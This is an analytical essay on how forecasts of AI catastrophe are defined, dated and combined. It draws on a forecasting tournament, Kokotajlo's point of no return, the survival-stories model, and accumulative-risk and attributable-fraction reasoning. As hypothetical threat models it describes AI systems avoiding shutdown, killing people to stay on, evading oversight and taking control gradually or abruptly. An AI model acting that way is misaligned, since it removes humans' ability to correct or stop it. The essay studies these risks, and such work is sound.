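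Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued on a forum, and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems capable of copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. The debate itself also did little to close the gap, as the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

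Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about milder outcomes and longer periods.

| What AI causes | Deadline | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 3023 | 30% | 40% |

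"Unrecoverable collapse" is a very demanding standard. The world economy has to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The six bad outcomes are much broader. Three are human extinction, whether through misuse of AI, by AI on purpose, or by AI by accident. The fourth is a fall of at least half in the human population. In the last two, average well-being is below 4 out of 10, either because people misuse AI or because AI is misaligned or has accidents. Rosenberg and colleagues worded the six to be mutually exclusive.

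The sceptics' 30% is easy to misread without these definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, for example, reports that sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years, just after giving superforecasters' 0.38% chance of *extinction* by 2100 from an earlier tournament. The extra centuries account for only part of the difference, though a reader could easily assume they explain all of it. With the deadline fixed at 2100, going from existential catastrophe to the six outcomes raises the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 7.6%. Moving the deadline to 3023 then multiplies it by about four.

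The same two changes reduce the ratio between the groups' medians. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median is more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the six outcomes by 2100 it is less than five times as high, and over a thousand years it is a third higher. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 27, then shrinks to 10. For a large fall in well-being through misuse by 2100, the sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%.

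Most of the sceptics' risk lies after 2100. Their medians for the six outcomes are 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. These sum to 39.6% rather than 30% because medians for separate questions needn't add up, as in the 2021 survey. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods.

A longer deadline can't lower a probability, but it needn't raise it to near certainty. A 7.6% risk over the 77 years to 2100 is about 0.1% a year, which would give a total of 64% by 3023 if it continued. The median sceptic's estimate of 30% therefore only makes sense if the danger eventually declines, perhaps because humanity learns to control AI or to live with it.

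None of the four questions measures gradual disempowerment. People could permanently lose all influence while most of them stayed alive and rated their lives at 6 out of 10, and even the thousand-year figure would not count that future. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without humanity quickly dying out, and gave about 10% to a takeover without extinction. An estimate of permanent loss of human control would still include those ten points.

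Rosenberg and colleagues asked a question closer to the slow pathway when they had participants estimate in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. They defined this as AI being at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't consider such a future bad, so these answers aren't risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Still, the median sceptic expected humans to lose their dominant position, about 350 years after the deadline in the main question.

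Sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics expected the delay because of a long tail of important tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a lag before institutions adopt what laboratories build. Their median chance that such AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. A gradual loss of human influence depends on wide use, so slow adoption could push it past 2100 even if it is likely eventually.

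### How a deadline changes the split

Suppose a forecaster defines abrupt takeover and gradual disempowerment so that they don't overlap. The forecaster thinks an abrupt takeover will probably happen within decades of powerful AI or not at all, while gradual disempowerment could take centuries.

| Deadline | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Total | Gradual share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
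| 2050 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 3023 | 12% | 12% | 24% | 50% |

All three rows describe one set of beliefs. Two people who shared those beliefs would seem to disagree about the size of the risk, and about whether the slow pathway deserves attention, if one gave the figures for 2050 and the other gave those for 3023. Adding the 9% for takeover from the 2050 row to the 12% for gradual disempowerment from the 3023 row gives 21%, which isn't the total for any deadline.

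Agreement can be just as misleading. A second forecaster might also give 10% by 2050 but expect no risk afterwards, because they think society will have either lost control or secured it by then. The two forecasts would match for 2050 but differ by 14 percentage points for 3023.

The 22 participants all gave estimates for the same deadlines, so the gap between the groups at 2100 is a real disagreement about this century. Much of that disagreement is about how fast events would unfold. One sceptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time for people to build superintelligent AI, for that AI to become misaligned, and then for it to try to kill everyone.

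Another sceptic questioned the deadlines, arguing that an AI that never dies would have no need to hurry and might prefer to sterilize humanity slowly. Asking about a quick catastrophe within roughly one human lifetime suits forecasters, but may have little to do with how an AI would plan. A moderator answered that the universe is expanding, so an AI that wants resources loses some every year, and that humans might build a rival if it waited. If the sceptic's argument is the stronger one, a deadline of 2100 probably misses more of the total risk.

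### Dating a loss of control that comes before the takeover

An estimate with a deadline also needs a rule for dating a catastrophe that takes decades. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before AI systems hold political power.

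Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a laboratory has contained a superhuman AI but can't align it, and competitors are about to release their own. The conquest may take years, but nobody can now prevent it. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians can no longer slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has left public debate so polarized that governments can't take the danger seriously. The second example is close to gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence over several years rather than in a day, and that this may already have begun.

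Suppose that in 6% of futures, humans have irreversibly lost control by 2045, though they still hold office and sign orders, and AI systems openly seize power in 2065. A forecaster asked for the chance of a permanent gradual loss of control before 2050 includes this 6%, and includes it again when asked separately for the chance of an AI takeover between 2050 and 2100. Adding the two answers counts these futures twice, even though the periods don't overlap. Using separate periods prevents double counting only if each catastrophe has a single date.

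If the endpoint is permanent loss of human control, the date should be 2045, provided that people would never have regained control even if somebody had prevented the seizure in 2065. In that case, the seizure only made the loss visible. If preventing it would have let people recover, the date is 2065, and the earlier decline had only weakened their control. A forecaster counting extinction has to use the date on which people die out, which could be later still.

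Some published questions already include such a rule. Christiano's 46% is his probability that humanity will have *irreversibly* messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI. A slow loss of influence that passed its point of no return in year eight would count, even if people kept some power until year forty. His 20% for mass death depends instead on when people die. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an unrecoverable collapse has to *begin* before 2100. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they realized that a collapse this century would count if it made extinction in 2120 or 2220 nearly certain.

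A point of no return is often hard to locate, and one critic of Kokotajlo doubted that it is a fact about the world. The critic compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 49 units is useless after five seconds, while a net twice as strong works until the tenth. The point of no return therefore depends on the net. Similarly, a country that can only pass laws may lose its chance to stop AI years before one that is willing to shut down its data centres. Kokotajlo accepted this and said that the date is always relative to some group and its current influence.

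A probability estimate should therefore state both its deadline and the remedies it assumes are possible. A forecaster who assumes people would shut down data centres if they had to will date many losses of control later than one who assumes they wouldn't, and so will put fewer of them before 2050. Counting each future once avoids double counting under either assumption, but two forecasters' totals for a given year are comparable only if they share the assumption.

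Passing Kokotajlo's point of no return also differs slightly from permanent loss of control, because people who can no longer do much to reduce a risk may still be lucky, for instance if the AI in the laboratory turns out to be friendly. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of reaching that point by 2050 and thinks three quarters of those futures end in permanent loss of control, the figure to include in the total is 15%.

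## A model of how humanity survives AI and the slow risks it leaves out

Most estimates of AI risk start from the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts instead from the ways humanity could survive and treats every other future as destruction. Forecasters using this method don't have to estimate slow and sudden failure separately, so they can't count a future twice by adding the two estimates. But they may count a future as survival even though people slowly lose control in it.

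### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories". In *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. In *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In *oversight*, some of these systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

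The stories come in a fixed order, and each matters only if the earlier ones have failed. The paper compares this to tossing up to four biased coins. Heads on any toss saves humanity, tails means tossing the next coin, and AI destroys humanity only if all four land tails. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each story, the probability of destruction is

P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A).

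This formula is correct whether or not the stories are independent, because every factor after the first is conditional on the earlier failures. The paper calculates the result for five imaginary forecasters. The table gives each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed (all figures in percent).

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
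|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.88 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.61 |

At each step, the pessimist thinks failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does, which compounds to a factor of 6,561 over four steps. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because they see serious obstacles to every story, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To estimate a risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined probability of 80% must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time if powerful AI arrived.

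In this model, destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. It excludes "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. In one version of the alignment story, AI systems take over world government but otherwise let humans flourish, and the model counts this as survival even if people never govern themselves again. The model covers a few thousand years, far longer than the forecasts that end in 2100.

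### Vredenburgh's objection

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that humanity may still be in danger after one of the four survival stories comes true. The objection draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. If AI progress stalls at a technical plateau, the calculation counts humanity as having survived and stops there. But AI systems that never become extremely powerful could still spread through connected political, economic and military institutions and weaken them, until some shock causes a catastrophe.

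Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank trying to wreck the economy. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so these shortfalls didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system could withstand shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point.

The comparison is also relevant to the chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider AI accidents one of the most plausible routes to a cultural plateau, because a frightening accident could persuade governments to act together. A system that absorbs every shock until it is close to collapse may not produce such an accident in time. Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks do with stress tests.

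In a set of replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that humanity could fail in ways their paper doesn't discuss, such as a nuclear war between the United States and China over AI before either has built a powerful system. But they say the model can in principle handle accumulative risk because it covers a long period. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, that future would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction.

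A survival story has to end in survival, so by definition it excludes a future in which AI slowly destroys humanity. But a forecaster's estimates may not follow that definition. Someone estimating the chance of a technical plateau will probably think about computing power and training data, and may never consider what mediocre AI could do to institutions over five centuries. In a separate commentary on the paper, Leonard Dung argues that an estimate depends on which scenarios the forecaster explicitly considered, not just on which ones the category logically includes. Dung was writing about overlooked ways to survive, but overlooking ways to fail distorts estimates for the same reason.

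The reply also doesn't cover futures that involve only a loss of control, because those count as survival under the paper's definition, however carefully the forecaster thinks about them.

### How much slow failure adds

Suppose a forecaster gives the four stories failure chances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The chance that all four fail is the product, 31.4%. Technical plateau accounts for 20% of all futures, cultural plateau for 16% (a fifth of the remaining 80%), alignment for 19.2% (30% of the remaining 64%), and oversight for 13.4% (30% of the remaining 44.8%).

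The forecaster now decides that a tenth of the futures in the first three stories end in gradual disempowerment. Perhaps a ban on more powerful systems leaves enough existing AI to do most of the world's work, or people lose their influence to AI that does what its developers want, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The three stories cover 55.2% of futures, so this adds 5.5 percentage points and raises the total to 36.9%. Nothing is counted twice, because the forecaster had previously counted all of those futures as safe.

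A forecaster who follows the definitions in the reply would reach the same total by raising the failure chances themselves. Only 18% of futures would count as a technical plateau, so the first failure chance would rise from 0.8 to 0.82, and those for cultural plateau and alignment would rise in a similar way. Oversight would still succeed in 13.4% of all futures, but more futures would reach that stage, so its failure chance would rise from 0.7 to about 0.73. The product of the four would then be 36.9%. Adding 5.5 points to that product would count the slow failures twice.

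The 36.9% may also cover a broader outcome than the 31.4%. If people in all the added futures keep their freedom in private life, the probability of destruction, as the paper defines it, is still 31.4%, and 36.9% is the probability of either destruction or a permanent loss of human control.

A gradual loss of control to misaligned systems should be treated separately, because the 31.4% may already include it. In such a future, AI has become powerful, its goals conflict with human interests, and nobody has managed to detect and disable it, so all four stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate how likely each means of destruction is, but they include gradual economic disempowerment among them, along with military weapons and an engineered virus. This is also why the example leaves the oversight futures unchanged. The dangerous systems in those futures are misaligned, so if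 humans slowly lost control to them, oversight would have failed.

Suppose the forecaster puts gradual disempowerment at 10% overall, with 4.5 points coming from cases where misaligned systems leave people no meaningful choices. If the original estimate covered those cases, only the other 5.5 points are new, and the total is 36.9% rather than 41.4%. The pathway adds only the probability of futures that the forecaster had previously counted as survival.

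So slow failure can add more to an optimistic estimate than to a pessimistic one. The next table applies the same assumption, that a tenth of the futures in the first three stories fail slowly, to the paper's five forecasters and to the example (all figures in percent).

| Forecaster | Destruction in the model | First three stories | A tenth of these | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
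| Moderate optimist | 6.25 | 87.5 | 8.75 | 15.0 |
| Alignment fan | 21.6 | 64.0 | 6.4 | 28.0 |
| Example | 31.4 | 55.2 | 5.5 | 36.9 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9 | 46.8 | 4.7 | 52.6 |
| Pessimist | 65.6 | 27.1 | 2.7 | 68.3 |

The strong optimist's risk rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. The original figure was tiny because each story is a backup if the earlier ones fail, but none protects against a slow failure after one has succeeded. An optimist might well think slow failure is much rarer than one in ten, but the total stays below 1% only if it follows in fewer than about one in a hundred of the futures they had counted as safe.

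Vredenburgh's point about missing warnings would also change the chain. If missing warnings raised the chance that a ban fails from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of destruction in the example would rise from 31.4% to 35.3%. Fewer futures would then count as safe, so the same tenth would add 5.0 points instead of 5.5, for a total of 40.2%.

### Upper and lower bounds

Dung regards the model's result as an upper bound on the risk, because the four stories may leave out some ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another in check, so no single system could destroy humanity even if most of them were misaligned. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare the model to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering only illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons to stay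 away. The list isn't complete, but a friend who stays away probably does so for one of those reasons.

The result is an upper bound only if the futures counted as survival end in survival. With the slow failures in the example, the chance of permanently losing control could be higher than 31.4% even though the forecaster has overlooked some ways to survive.

Dung suggests calculating a lower bound by adding up the probabilities of particular stories of destruction, each conditional on the earlier stories not having happened. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This can reveal a slow pathway that the survival model missed. Suppose the forecaster separately gives abrupt takeover a 25% chance, and gradual disempowerment a 16% chance if no takeover happens. The second figure applies to 75% of futures, so it adds 12 points and brings the lower bound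 to 37%. Since this exceeds the upper bound of 31.4%, the forecaster should check whether some of those 12 points were counted as survival in the first model. The two calculations may also have used different definitions of failure.

### Supposing that the earlier stories failed

Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities can also give too low a number if the forecaster doesn't estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened. The 0.7 for oversight should be its chance of failing in a world where no scientific barrier appeared, no ban held, and alignment didn't work. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), warned that forecasters often judge the later stages by what they believe today instead.

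Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which implied a less than 2% chance of winning the nomination. Once Trump had passed four, the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave 74%. A candidate who gets through four hard stages is probably stronger than the forecaster assumed. Similarly, if three survival stories have failed, AI is probably harder to control, or governments less competent, than the forecaster expected.

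How much this matters depends on how much the safeguards' weaknesses overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

In the example, suppose 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 were each story's chance of failing, with no assumption about the others. The probability that all four fail could then be anywhere from 0% to 70%. It can't exceed 70%, the smallest of the four chances. It could be zero because the chances of success (20%, 20%, 30% and 30%) add up to 100%, so each possible future might have exactly one story that succeeds. If the failures were independent, the probability would again be 31.4%.

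Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how one such dependence changes the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk of destruction. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight relies on aligned AI, that chance drops from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to about 9.4%. Grossi also treats a ban as a crude form of oversight. If the 50% is split equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and methods that need neither, only 16.7% remains once both alignment and a ban have failed, and the risk becomes 10.4%.

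These corrections apply only to someone who gave oversight 50% without assuming that the earlier stories had failed. The paper defines its 50% as conditional on those failures, so it needs no adjustment. If the forecaster in the example had made this mistake, and half of their 30% for oversight relied on aligned AI, oversight's chance of failing would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and the chance of destruction from 31.4% to 38.1%. That 6.7-point rise is larger than the 5.5 points for gradual disempowerment, and the two changes together give a total of 43.6%.

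The way an earlier story failed can also matter. Grossi describes a world that tries to ban powerful AI after an accident. Research funding disappears, but a powerful system eventually emerges, mostly by improving itself, and people face it with outdated methods of control. Suppose oversight fails with probability 0.6 if nobody attempted a ban and 0.9 if a ban collapsed, and that a ban collapsed in a third of the futures that get this far. The weighted average is the 0.7 used in the example. A forecaster who pictured only a world that never attempted a ban would use 0.6 and put the probability of destruction at 26.9%.

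## Slow erosion that ends in a sudden collapse

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, small disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

An accumulative catastrophe has gradual causes but ends in a sudden event, so a forecaster could reasonably count it in an estimate for gradual failure and again in an estimate for sudden failure.

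### How small harms could lead to a collapse

Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis the conventional view. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the existential risk book *The Precipice* (2020) and describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Her main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system acquires computing power because that helps with almost any goal, and it may kill people so that they can't switch it off. One system starts the process, its effects reach every part of society, and each success makes the next one easier.

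In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause separate, smaller problems in the economy, politics and the armed forces. People recover from some of these, but the problems also make each other worse. For example, a government that expands AI surveillance meets resistance and responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a modest shock can make it collapse suddenly.

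Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life and five kinds of harm have built up.

- Manipulation: AI-generated fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
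- Surveillance and loss of trust: people change how they behave because someone may be watching.
- Economic instability: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and automated trading makes markets volatile.
- Loss of rights: constant monitoring has eroded privacy, and people keep dissenting opinions to themselves.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cut off essential services, and the unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that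 irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

She doesn't specify who launches the cyberattack. If a power-seeking AI system launched it and ended up in control, the catastrophe would also be an abrupt takeover, but it wouldn't be if human criminals were responsible.

One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing a recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but gives much less reason to think it would be existential, meaning that the survivors could never rebuild.

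Another reason for doubt is that many things have to go wrong together. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Wiblin suspects that vivid details make stories of multiple failures convincing, which would be another case of the conjunction fallacy. Ord points out that two independent events, each with a one in 100 probability, will coincide only once in 10,000 cases. Arguments about "double catastrophes" therefore usually depend on the events being correlated.

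Kasirzadeh argues that each harm makes the others more likely, which is a reason to expect them to be correlated. Suppose each of the five harms has a 30% chance of becoming severe. If they are independent, all five become severe in only 0.24% of futures. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, all five become severe in 12.3%. The probability of the whole scenario depends mostly on the strength of these links, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, but she gives no probability and describes quantifying accumulative risk as an open problem.

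### A two-stage model

A simple model with invented numbers can still show how the estimates fit together. The endpoint is permanent loss of human control. Suppose a forecaster gives serious erosion a 40% chance and expects an AI takeover in 25% of the worlds with erosion and 10% of those without it. Of the worlds with erosion but no takeover, 20% end in gradual disempowerment.

| Future | Calculation | Probability |
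|---|---|---|
| Erosion, then takeover | 40% × 25% | 10% |
| Erosion, then gradual disempowerment | 40% × 75% × 20% | 6% |
| Erosion, but no permanent loss of control | 40% × 75% × 80% | 24% |
| Takeover without erosion | 60% × 10% | 6% |
| Neither erosion nor takeover | 60% × 90% | 54% |

Takeover has a probability of 10% + 6%, or 16%. Gradual disempowerment without a takeover adds another 6%, so the total risk is 22%.

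Now suppose the forecaster labels every catastrophe that follows erosion "gradual". That category includes the 10% for takeover after erosion and the 6% for gradual disempowerment, which also makes 16%. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 32%, which counts the 10 points for takeover after erosion twice. Subtracting those points once, as the addition rule requires, gives 22% again.

The model leaves out a perfect storm in which no AI system takes control. If the forecaster thought that a twelfth of the 24% for erosion without permanent loss of control ended in an irreversible collapse, that would add 2 percentage points and raise the total from 22% to 24%. Those futures would have gradual causes and a sudden ending, but no takeover. They need their own row, because adding them to both the "gradual" and the "sudden" estimate would count them twice.

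### How much of the risk erosion causes

Someone deciding what to work on needs to know how much each remedy would reduce the total. That depends on the probabilities in the table and also on whether erosion causes the extra takeovers.

Suppose erosion does raise the chance of takeover. If people prevented all erosion, the chance of takeover would be 10% in every world, and there would be no gradual disempowerment, because in this model it always starts with erosion. The total chance of failure would fall by 12 points, from 22% to 10%. If people prevented every takeover but not erosion, 20% of worlds with erosion would end in gradual disempowerment. That is 8% of all worlds, so the total would fall by 14 points.

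The two cuts add up to 26 points, more than the total risk of 22%, because both include some catastrophes that people could have prevented in either way. We assume that erosion never prevents a takeover. Of the 10 points for takeover after erosion, 4 would then have happened without the erosion, since takeover has a 10% chance even in worlds with no erosion. The other 6 needed it. We also assume that a fifth of the worlds in each of these two groups would have ended in gradual disempowerment if someone had stopped the takeover.

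| What would have prevented the catastrophe | Share of all futures |
|---|---|
| Preventing erosion or preventing takeover | 4.8% |
| Only preventing erosion | 7.2% |
| Only preventing takeover | 9.2% |
| Only preventing both | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **22%** |

The 4.8% consists of takeovers that needed the erosion, in worlds where people would otherwise have kept control. The 7.2% consists of all 6 points of gradual disempowerment, plus 1.2 points of takeovers that needed the erosion, in worlds that would otherwise have ended in gradual disempowerment. Adding the two cuts counts the 4.8% twice and leaves out the 0.8%, so the sum is 26% instead of 22%.

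The results would be different if erosion were a sign of danger but had no effect on takeovers. For example, very rapid AI progress might make both more likely. All the probabilities in the two-stage model could stay the same, but preventing erosion would leave the chance of takeover at 16% and reduce the total risk by only 6 points. Preventing takeover would still reduce it by 14 points. The two reductions would now add up to 20 points, less than the total risk of 22%. The other 2 points come from worlds where a takeover happens but gradual disempowerment would have happened if the takeover had failed, so people would have to prevent both to avoid a catastrophe.

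### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty dividing a disease among its causes. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both.

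If people who smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 142%. In the simplest breakdown, one case would have happened anyway, three needed only smoking, two needed only alcohol, and six needed both, so those six are counted in both fractions.

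In the two-stage model, erosion has an attributable fraction of 12 out of 22, or 55%, and takeover has one of 14 out of 22, or 64%. Together they make 26 out of 22, or 118%. The sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit because several causes can contribute to a single case, so takeover's 64% does not limit erosion to 36%. Rothman and Greenland describe critics who assumed such a limit when they disputed an unpublished paper from the 1970s, in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed up to 40% of cancer to exposures at work. The critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and concluded that much less than 40% remained, even though diet, smoking and a chemical at work can all contribute to the same case of cancer.

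The causes of a single case can also be years apart. In another of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later they slip on an icy path and break a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture. People usually single out the final cause. For example, they say that flipping a switch turned on the light and forget the wiring. In the perfect storm, the cyberattack is the obvious cause because it came last, but the blackouts might not have led to a collapse if the earlier harms hadn't weakened society.

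Erosion also causes some of its damage through takeover, and health researchers have to allow for similar indirect effects. *The Promise of Prevention* examines four risk factors in the United States. One of them, excess weight, does harm partly by raising two of the others, blood pressure and blood sugar, so adding the deaths from each factor would generally overestimate their combined effect. Estimates for "catastrophes due to erosion" and "catastrophes due to takeover" overlap in much the same way, even if the forecaster has calculated both correctly.

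### Risks and risk factors

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord uses separate terms for these two ways of dividing the total. An existential *risk* is a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an asteroid. Ord measures a *risk factor* by how much lower the total would be without it. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that removing the threat of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of that, or one in 60. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also defines the opposite, a security factor, which lowers the probability of catastrophe. Ord suggests that better education might be one.

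In the two-stage model, takeover and gradual disempowerment are risks, with probabilities of 16% and 6% that add up to 22%. Erosion is a risk factor that accounts for 12 points of that total if it causes the extra takeovers. Gradual disempowerment contributes 6 of those points, and the increased chance of takeover contributes the other 6. Adding the 12 points to the 22% would count them twice because the total already includes them.

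Ord notes that the sizes of risk factors don't have to add up to the whole, because removing one changes how much removing the next reduces the risk. In the model, removing erosion first cuts the total by 12 points, and preventing takeover then cuts it by another 10. In the reverse order, preventing takeover cuts it by 14 points and removing erosion by another 8. The total falls by 22 points either way. Someone who needs shares that add up could average the two orders, giving 10 points to erosion and 12 to takeover, but these averages are an accounting convention and don't predict how much either remedy would reduce the risk alone.

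A participant in the forum discussion *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* doubted that the distinction means much. If erosion makes takeover more likely, then learning of a takeover also makes it more likely that erosion had occurred. In the model, erosion raises the chance of takeover from 16% to 25%, and learning of a takeover raises the chance of erosion from 40% to 62.5%, both by a factor of about 1.56. The participant also imagined a pandemic that devastates humanity, followed by a war that ends civilization. People usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, but here the war would seem to be the risk merely because it came last.

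Someone replied that this is a general difficulty with defining causes. Newton's equation relating force, mass and acceleration doesn't specify what causes what, even though pushing a sofa causes it to move. Probabilities don't specify this either. Erosion is a cause of takeover because changing the amount of erosion would change the chance of takeover, and no table of probabilities can establish that. The same numbers are therefore compatible with either a 12-point or a 6-point benefit from preventing erosion.

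The size of a risk factor also doesn't show how worthwhile it is to work on. Ord calls the concept dangerous because people could use it to justify generic work on problems that already get plenty of attention. A large factor may be one that almost everything affects, so each person's contribution is tiny. In the model, a programme that prevented 1% of erosion would lower the total by 0.12 percentage points, while one that prevented 5% of takeovers for the same money would lower it by 0.7 points.

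Estimates of AI risk can also overlap with estimates for other dangers, depending on how an AI catastrophe is defined. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* included cases where AI was a significant risk factor and no catastrophe would have occurred without it. Under that definition, a nuclear war that AI helped to start would count as an AI catastrophe. It would also count in most estimates of nuclear war risk, so the two totals can't simply be added.

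### When one catastrophe prevents another

Gradual disempowerment has a probability of 6% in the model, but it would be 8% if takeover were impossible. Worlds with both erosion and a takeover have a total probability of 10%, and a fifth of them would otherwise have ended in gradual disempowerment. The 6% excludes those 2 percentage points because the takeover came first.

Takeover is here what statisticians call a competing risk, an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can no longer die of heart disease. The commonly used Kaplan–Meier estimator treats patients who died of something else as if they had left the study. For people admitted to hospital in Ontario with heart failure, it gave a 43.0% risk of cardiovascular death within five years,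 compared with 36.8% from the method that allows for other deaths.

The 43.0% figure roughly corresponds to the 8% in the model, since both assume that nothing else can happen first. Austin and colleagues warn that such estimates, calculated separately for each cause, add up to more than the overall risk of dying. The same happens if the forecaster adds the 16% for takeover to the 8%, which gives 24%, 2 points too high.

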